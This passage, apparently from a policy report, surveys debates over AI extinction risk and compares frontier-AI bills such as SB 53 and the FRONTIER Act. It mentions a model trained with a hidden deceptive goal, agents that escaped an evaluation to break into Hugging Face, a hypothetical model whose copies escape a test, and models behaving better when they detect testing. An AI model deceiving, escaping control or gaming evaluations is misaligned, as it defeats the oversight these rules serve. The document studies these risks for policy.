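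According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), MIRI's president, Nate Soares, compares the AI race to a bus heading for a cliff and says the driver should brake before the passengers argue about the exact odds. Brian McGrail compared it to a risky flight. An inspection can make an aircraft safe to fly but can't help a bus that is going over a cliff. Someone who thinks researchers can learn to make superintelligence safe by testing weaker models will prefer McGrail's comparison, but Soares thinks the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

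### Two statements about the same danger

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling on the world to treat possible human extinction from AI as a priority, as it should pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did Bengio, Hinton, more than 100 professors of AI and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune (2023) that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with this problem in time.

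The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, kept the text short because a longer statement can weaken its core message. Brevity also let him leave out any remedy, so signing did not commit anyone to stop what they were doing. Amodei could take the sentence as a reason for careful companies to lead, and Bengio could take it as a reason for governments to step in.

The Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bengio and Hinton signed again, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

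Their absence is unsurprising, since their companies were trying to build what the statement would prohibit. Even a company that believed it had solved the safety problem would have to persuade most other scientists, and then the public, before the ban could be lifted. People outside the companies could also have doubts, because the statement did not define superintelligence or explain how to measure public support or enforce a ban in China.

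The same pattern had appeared in March 2023, when Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the institute's pause letter but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Two months later the company heads signed the statement, which proposed no remedy, but Musk and Wozniak did not.

The 2025 statement divided the people who had agreed about the danger, but it attracted many others. The Center for AI Safety described its signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from left and right. More than 50,000 people had signed by then, and the Future of Life Institute now lists about 134,000. The 2023 and 2025 lists are not directly comparable, because the organisers of the 2023 statement were recruiting experts and confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, while the later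 campaign also sought a large number of signatures.

### Should a careful company build it first?

The sharpest dispute among people who fear catastrophe is about Anthropic. Amodei argues that rivals would carry on without him, and the company's founders also believed that safety research requires advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 experiment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, planned to train a version of Claude with a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the deception, which researchers can test only on a model capable of deceiving people.

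Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads the race and 20% if a careless one does. Someone who thinks the race will happen anyway should want the careful company to lead, even though a 10% chance is appalling. But staying out could be safer if the company's presence makes an international halt less likely. With these numbers, the company should stay out only if its absence would more than halve the chance that the race continues. This assumes that the company would stay in front and would not speed everyone else up, and halt advocates dispute both points.

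They also think Anthropic makes a halt less likely by making AI development respectable. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argued in a debate that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported that his opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, considers Anthropic the most insidious of the AI companies. In *Anthropic delenda est*, she argues that it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be built safely, when neither Anthropic nor anyone else knows that it can.

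Jacob Coxon brought this argument to the public. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a thread that received tens of millions of views. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not be launched "from a private company's Slack".

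*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. But this time, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed publicly. Hubinger, by then the company's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

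These replies make it hard to argue that talk of extinction is only marketing, although researchers can be sincerely wrong and have no track record on a question like this. Hubinger's figure is not unusual. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI.

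Coxon asked for less than the headlines suggested. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reported that he was optimistic about pacing agreements between American companies and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that he has since pledged to donate his equity.

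Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. He had similar fears but a different plan, which was to join METR and check frontier AI companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly through luck.

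Bengio wants many more people to leave frontier AI companies. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he accepted that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that safety work inside a company does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the claim that one company or country must win because the others are worse, since he thinks none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

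Whether this is good advice depends on who leaves and who replaces them. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his resignation slowed Anthropic somewhat. When a safety researcher leaves, the company loses some of its safety work and may hire a replacement who is less worried about the risks. Bengio answers that such researchers could do more good at places like LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He founded LawZero and has an interest in recruiting them, but founding it also suggests that he believes what he says.

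### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accused it of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urged readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

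At least 80 people had signed at the launch, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included Soares, Elmore, Miotti and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, one of the best-known accelerationists, who posts online as Beff Jezos, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of the AI safety movement. Tribe and McKibben, who had signed alongside Amodei in 2023, signed this petition against his company. Neither Bengio nor Hinton is on the list.

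Hendrycks admits that the signatories disagree about almost everything else. As in 2023, he united them by leaving out any remedy. Verdon could sign to object to one company's power without supporting a slowdown, even though Soares signed because he wants everyone to stop. The Future of Life Institute added a demand in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

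Anthropic's own documents support the first accusation. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the company told investors in its stock-market filing that each version of Claude can help build the next one, and called this "virtuous cycle" a potential advantage over competitors. Two months earlier, Amodei had written that self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Nobody disputes that Anthropic is both warning about AI and building it, but there is disagreement over whether a responsible company could do both.

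The charge about safety pledges is half right. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if competitors went ahead. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Exame, the company now says it will consider a delay if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of catastrophe. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. The change seriously weakens the pledge, because Anthropic no longer has to consider stopping when it is behind. But Anthropic didn't make the change quietly, since it published the new policy and Jared Kaplan defended it in Time.

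Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It proposed changes to SB 1047 and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. A year later it endorsed SB 53. The Center for AI Safety believes Anthropic supports rules it already meets and resists any that would limit its plans. The bill that leaked in October fits that description, but Amodei's November request for a limit on self-improvement does not.

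Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that compete with Claude. Other critics of Anthropic did not sign, including the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the text was too strong. Hendrycks said that some organisations agreed in private but feared losing relationships or funding. That is plausible in a field with few large donors, but impossible to check.

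### Researchers who would start somewhere else

Some critics think proposals across this whole range, from disclosure rules to a halt, misdirect effort. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it could automate AI research. But they expect people and organisations to change slowly, and think this will determine how fast AI's effects arrive. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

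They therefore put institutional reform first, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A resilient society could limit the damage when a dangerous model gets out, for example because hospitals had patched their software before an attack. Resilience has an advantage over a ban because it still helps if some country or company ignores the rules. It helps much less if Soares is right, because nobody can recover from extinction. The safeguards coalition could adopt most of this programme without giving up testing, and the disagreement is mainly about which of the two should get scarce money and political attention.

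The AI ethics camp has a more basic objection, which Müller and Spielkamp make in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. They criticize reasoning that multiplies a small probability of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, so that even a 1% chance outweighs any present injustice. They add that the probabilities are only experts' opinions about something that has never happened, so the arithmetic looks more exact than it is.

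They also suspect that the companies find this fear convenient, because worrying about extinction costs them nothing. Their profits continue if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. That argument was more persuasive before governments began to consider blocking models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes, while people have used Claude for fraud and, recently, to steal Mexican government data.

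Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the crowding-out claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public, but it does not settle what happens to grants or legislators' time, which are more limited than worry. Müller and Spielkamp point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research.

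Many safety advocates reply that both camps need the same kind of oversight. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks argued that governments should address the risk of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. An auditor with access to a model can check it for both discrimination and knowledge of pathogens, and whistleblower protection helps an employee who reports either. The overlap ends where laws apply only to the largest models. A rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations does not help a person refused a loan by a crude scoring program, nor would a ban on superintelligence.

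### Do radicals help moderates?

Halt advocates could affect what the safeguards coalition achieves even if they never win a ban. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It can help a moderate group when extreme demands make that group look reasonable and governments or donors turn to it as the safer partner, but it can also hurt when the public or hostile politicians blame the whole movement for its most extreme members.

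The idea owes much to Herbert Haines. In a 1984 paper on the finances of American civil rights organisations, he found that outside donations to moderate organisations rose between 1957 and 1970 as Black radicalism grew. It is hard to know how much of the increase the radicals caused, because much else changed in those years.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements in 2022, with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, because the moderates seemed less extreme by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not. There is also some evidence from real protests, though it is weaker. After Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022, Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that people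 who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of the moderate group Friends of the Earth. The study followed the same people over time but had no comparison group.

Violence seems to be less useful. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared nonviolent mass campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that an armed movement alongside them had no consistent effect on their success and tended to reduce participation.

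MIRI and ControlAI have a radical agenda but use mostly conventional tactics, such as books, open letters and lobbying. If the experiments apply to AI, these groups may improve the moderates' image less than one would expect, though nobody appears to have tested this. Amodei's call for pacing may have sounded milder because others were demanding a ban, but it also came shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, and the two influences are hard to separate.

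There are signs of the negative effect. The Dossier divides "AI doomers" into Anthropic loyalists and supporters of a shutdown, then says both want to take power from ordinary people and give it to a central authority. A reader who accepts this has no reason to prefer a testing law to a ban. Leicht warned in the title of a 2025 essay against building an AI safety movement, and wrote that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control".

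The positive effect also depends on the public seeing the moderates as a trustworthy alternative. By November 2026, leading halt advocates were telling investors and voters that Anthropic, the richest supporter of binding rules, could not be trusted.

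## Rules against catastrophic risk: disclosure, testing and the power to block a model

Most of the rules that the safeguards coalition now asks for first appeared in a California bill that failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) calls it the first American bill to focus specifically on extreme risks from frontier models. After the bill failed, its supporters won a series of narrower state laws. Since the summer of 2026, they have been trying to get Congress to enact some of the rules they gave up.

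### SB 1047 and its veto

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down completely, report safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo an outside audit every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty attack or a cyberattack costing at least $500 million. California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused or materially enabled such harm. Cloud-computing companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

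The Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode co-sponsored the bill, and Bengio, Hinton and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Their best argument was that a developer might be sued over what strangers did with an open model, which anyone can alter and run on their own computers once it is published.

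Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics and industry experts to recommend an alternative.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, met more of the companies' objections than the governor's. It dropped the liability provisions, the shutdown duty and the rules for cloud providers, but kept a threshold based on size, the feature Newsom had criticised. He signed it anyway. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 after, it said, carefully considering the lessons of SB 1047. Legislators elsewhere seem to have learned from SB 1047 too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had made no progress, while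 modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### What the transparency laws require

SB 53 covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

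California's law does not set a level of safety that models must meet. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own safety plan or makes false statements about it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A vague plan is hard to violate, and a fine of that size would be small for a company as rich as Anthropic. As Anthropic pointed out, the law made compulsory what the company and its main rivals already did voluntarily. The law makes it harder for companies to abandon their safety practices quietly, but does not require them to improve those practices.

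Companies must report critical safety incidents to the governor's emergency office within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025), or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it might not have qualified.

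The whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Employers may not punish them for reporting a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public, and large companies must give them an anonymous reporting channel. Other employees who discover the same danger have to rely on ordinary employment law.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the bill would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to California's law. The act still gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator oversees the law. Unlike California's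 law, the act has no whistleblower section.

Illinois followed in 2026 with its own transparency law, SB 315. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that people were soon discussing what states could add next, including accreditation for auditors, safety standards and mandatory third-party model evaluations. A bill before the Massachusetts senate would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic split from other large technology companies over the bill.

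### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

Amodei's essay comparing AI regulation to aircraft certification came with a more detailed plan, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The plan would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's and the same as the one in the European Union's AI Act.

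These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish the results, issue a risk report every six months and tell the government about serious incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, examine the company's most capable models and publish its own opinion of the danger.

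Under the framework, the company runs the required tests itself, and the evaluator gives a second opinion. That is less than Amodei's essay suggests, because he wrote of mandatory testing by a qualified third party, which sounds as if the third party would run the tests. Anthropic would ideally like a government agency to do the evaluator's work, but it does not think any agency is ready.

The framework is least definite about blocking models, for which it offers legislators a set of options. An agency could act if a company had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had lacked time or access, or if someone had found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards. The agency could then fine the company, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

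Anthropic had reason to worry about how a government might use the power to block a model. The Pentagon had banned the company in February 2026, and in June the administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, criticised officials for improvising with powers Congress never designed for AI and for denying the company due process.

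The framework therefore suggests several limits. The agency might have to ask a court for every penalty, with a fast track for emergencies. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and companies could quickly challenge its decisions. Legislators could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk and let it intervene only after one of the listed failures. That last limit protects a company from a hostile official, but it makes the public depend heavily on the evaluator. If the evaluator missed a danger that government scientists had spotted, the agency could not act until one of those failures occurred.

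### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, traces it to a 269-page draft they released in June. They split the draft into separate bills and introduced this one, which contains the rules on catastrophic risk, on 23 July.

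The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's 10^26 threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It sorts companies by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Company | Size over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The above, plus a published safety plan and a yearly audit |
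| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | All of the above, plus continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains how the audit differs from the assessment. An auditor checks whether a large company has followed its plan, while a licensed evaluator judges whether a very large company's safety practices are good enough. California's law does not require that judgment.

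A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model that might cure several cancers could therefore be allowed to carry more risk than one that writes advertisements. The bill gives no method for comparing cured patients with a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent evaluators could easily disagree.

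Evaluators would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say what it was doing about any recommendations, and the evaluator another seven to say whether that was adequate. A company that skipped these steps could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for a company that answers on time but rejects the advice, though it lets Commerce write rules on when companies must take corrective action. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and strongly supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways of pushing companies to close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

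If a catastrophic risk were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could immediately suspend a model's development, release or internal use without going to court and, if there was no time, without warning the company. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid it by renaming the model. Violating the order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could bring up to ten years in prison.

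To guard against abuse, the power expires quickly. A first order lasts at most 45 days, and the company can demand a hearing at which the government must justify it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at the time. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days, and the company can challenge a final order in federal court. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. A future administration that gave that reason for repeating what happened to Anthropic in June would have to follow it.

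Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed improvements on the earlier draft but pointed to a gap in the timetable. The bill would override state laws on the same subjects as soon as it passed. Commerce would then have 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large companies would have another year after the first evaluator got a licence. If everyone used all the time allowed, assessments would start at least 18 months after the state laws were overridden. The group also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. Members of the public may report incidents confidentially, but nothing in the bill protects an employee who does so from being fired.

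In September 2026, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a vote on a combined package was possible in December. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said the only bill with a chance before 2027 was a Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

### The draft that Politico published

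Anthropic's own bill became public on 16 October. It required much the same disclosures as the FRONTIER Act, and it would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The two bills differed mainly in who would check the companies and how the government could stop them.

Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but not need a licence. Companies could choose and pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model.

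The October draft was weaker than Anthropic's June framework in some respects. The framework had suggested that an agency could act if the risk of catastrophe was "significant" or if nobody had evaluated a model properly. Under the draft, the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft also dropped automated research as a ground for blocking a model.

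*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz's collection of responses to the bill, includes objections from Nathan Calvin of Encode, who thought the bill would make the country less safe than existing law does. He objected that, to suspend a model, Commerce would have to show that no lesser measure could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would owe its finding no deference. The draft would require the judge to consider the harm of a suspension to the developer, but not the harm to the public from leaving the model running. States would also lose their own power to suspend dangerous models.

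Other critics compared the draft with Anthropic's promises. In June the company had said that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law "at least as strong" as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) reported that Wiener questioned whether the draft met that standard. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, thought it plainly did not, and asked how anyone could watch the Hugging Face break-in and still consider a plan from June sufficient.

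Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information and liked that it kept evaluators employed continuously. He agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers and on letting regulators write detailed rules, but noted that a president could most easily use these provisions against a company he disliked. Someone who cares a great deal about catastrophe could therefore still not want this administration to have such powers.

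That is the best defence of the draft, and it justifies involving a judge. But it does not justify telling the judge to weigh only one side's losses, or explain why the draft does not require evaluators to be licensed, since an unlicensed evaluator offers no protection from a vindictive president.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October. Mowshowitz reproduces most of the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to rewrite the section on state laws so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He said it was probably time to reconsider the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which Anthropic had copied from California. He added that the company was looking into stricter incident reporting and would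 soon propose requirements for independent evaluators, but was still working out how to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one.

He still wanted a judge involved, and wrote that the power to halt a model needed a check against abuse, although the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz answered that some AI failures are irreversible, so the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

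### One model under five sets of rules

A hypothetical company earns $10 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI. It trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. Tests show that Heron can guide a trained biologist through most of the work of making a dangerous virus, so the company adds filters to block such requests. Before release, copies of Heron escape from a test and break into another firm's servers, but nobody is hurt. The company releases Heron anyway. Three months later, an outside evaluator finds that a determined user could get past the filters, though there is no sign anyone has.

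| Rules | The break-in | The release | The weak filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Report within 72 hours | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Attorney general can ask a court to intervene |
| SB 53 | Probably no report | Legal, with a published report | Company must follow its own plan |
| Anthropic, June | Probably no report | Legal, with published test results | Agency may be able to fine the company or restrict Heron |
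| Anthropic, October | Report | Legal, with a published report | No suspension, because the danger is not imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | Report within 72 hours | Legal, with a published report | Evaluator recommends repairs; no suspension yet |

Only the vetoed bill contains a general ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. Under the others, Heron can be released unless someone has already found grounds to intervene. Both of Anthropic's texts and the FRONTIER Act are therefore less strict than aircraft certification, under which a plane may not carry passengers until a regulator has approved its design.

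Whether rules cover an incident like the break-in can depend on how they define a loss of control. SB 53 and Anthropic's June framework count a loss of control only if it hurts someone, a condition the FRONTIER Act leaves out. Anthropic's October draft added a duty to report when a model breaks out of its test environment and gets into outside systems, which Cimino presented as a response to the summer's incidents.

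Suppose the evaluator learns of a group using Heron to make the virus. The danger is imminent, and under either federal bill the evaluator must alert Commerce within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend Heron that day. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would first have to persuade a judge, who must take the company's losses into account. If all the company's revenue came from Heron, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion, more than the same bill's threshold for catastrophic property damage. A sensible judge would still stop a pandemic, but might hesitate if the evidence was uncertain, as it probably would be.

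Finally, suppose the company had used a more efficient method to train an equally capable Heron with 6 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not apply to the model, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power against it, but Anthropic's June framework would still cover it.

### Thresholds that age

Because training has become more efficient, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators chose that threshold as a stand-in for danger because a company can calculate how much computing power a model will need before training starts, but nobody knows exactly what the model can do until it exists.

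Lowering the threshold tenfold would postpone the problem by only about two years if the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Someone therefore has to keep adjusting the threshold, and proposals differ on who. Under California's law, a state department reviews the definition every year. Anthropic wants an agency to do the same, and suggests eventually replacing the computing threshold with one based on what models can do. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations for government testing before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a new definition, but only Congress could have approved it.

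The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to review the threshold at least every two years and aim to cover whichever models present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But the bill only allows Commerce to *raise* the threshold, and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. As written, the law would cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous models, and regulators could only ask Congress for an amendment.

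A lower threshold covers more companies. David Sacks complained that the one in Anthropic's October draft could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The June framework addressed this concern, as it would exempt any company below $500 million in AI revenue and $1 billion in research spending, however large its models were.

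Legislators could go further and drop the computing threshold, so that the law covered the most capable models of every company above a certain size, as measured by spending. Spending is easy to audit, and the rule would not become outdated whenever someone improved an algorithm. It would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, the possibility Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. A threshold based on capabilities would cover that company, but someone would have to test its model to determine whether the law applied.

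### Evaluators who need their clients

A company that chooses and pays its evaluator can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Bullock thinks a law must at least license evaluators to prevent this, because they would otherwise compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. A careful company might still choose a good evaluator without licensing, but the law also has to constrain less careful rivals.

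Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would have to prove its independence from the AI industry to get a licence. It could lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and the company had ignored it. That would give evaluators a reason to be strict. But the bill would also protect them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless somebody could prove wilful misconduct. Few organisations would dare to evaluate a frontier model without this immunity, but it means that a merely careless evaluator would risk little more than its licence.

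Anthropic's June framework includes two ideas that go beyond licensing and were not in the October draft. Companies could pay into a common fund, and the government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones at random. Both would make an evaluator's income depend less on its client's satisfaction.

Pollution auditing provides good evidence for this kind of reform. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned by lot, paid from a central pool and spot-checked. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then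 polluted less.

The spot checks worked because a second person could measure the same chimney. No comparable instrument exists for measuring the chance that a model will escape control, so a regulator would find it harder to catch an AI evaluator who distorted the results. Random assignment and pooled payment should still help, since they reduce the evaluator's motive to distort them.

### Dangers that tests miss

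The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the most important requirements in OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal law, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. The objection also applies to Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors chose not to write any particular test into the law. Evaluators would propose their own methods when they applied for a licence, and Commerce could revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. Fathom regards this flexibility as the bill's main strength, though it also means that Congress would be voting for a standard before anyone knew how to measure compliance with it.

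Some dangers arise before a company has a finished model to test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on an unreleased model, and they escaped during an evaluation. A check just before release would have come too late, so it matters that the FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use. Anthropic's October draft would also let a court halt internal use, a power its June framework did not clearly include. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better. Evaluators are more likely to notice this with continuous access than in a single examination.

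Tests also provide little information about how a failure would spread. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails. For example, a cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory, and no company's policy sets out who would do what in response. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for specified emergencies. Each plan would list the triggers for action and the resources the organisation had committed. A public authority could then look for gaps and contradictions between the plans before an emergency occurred.

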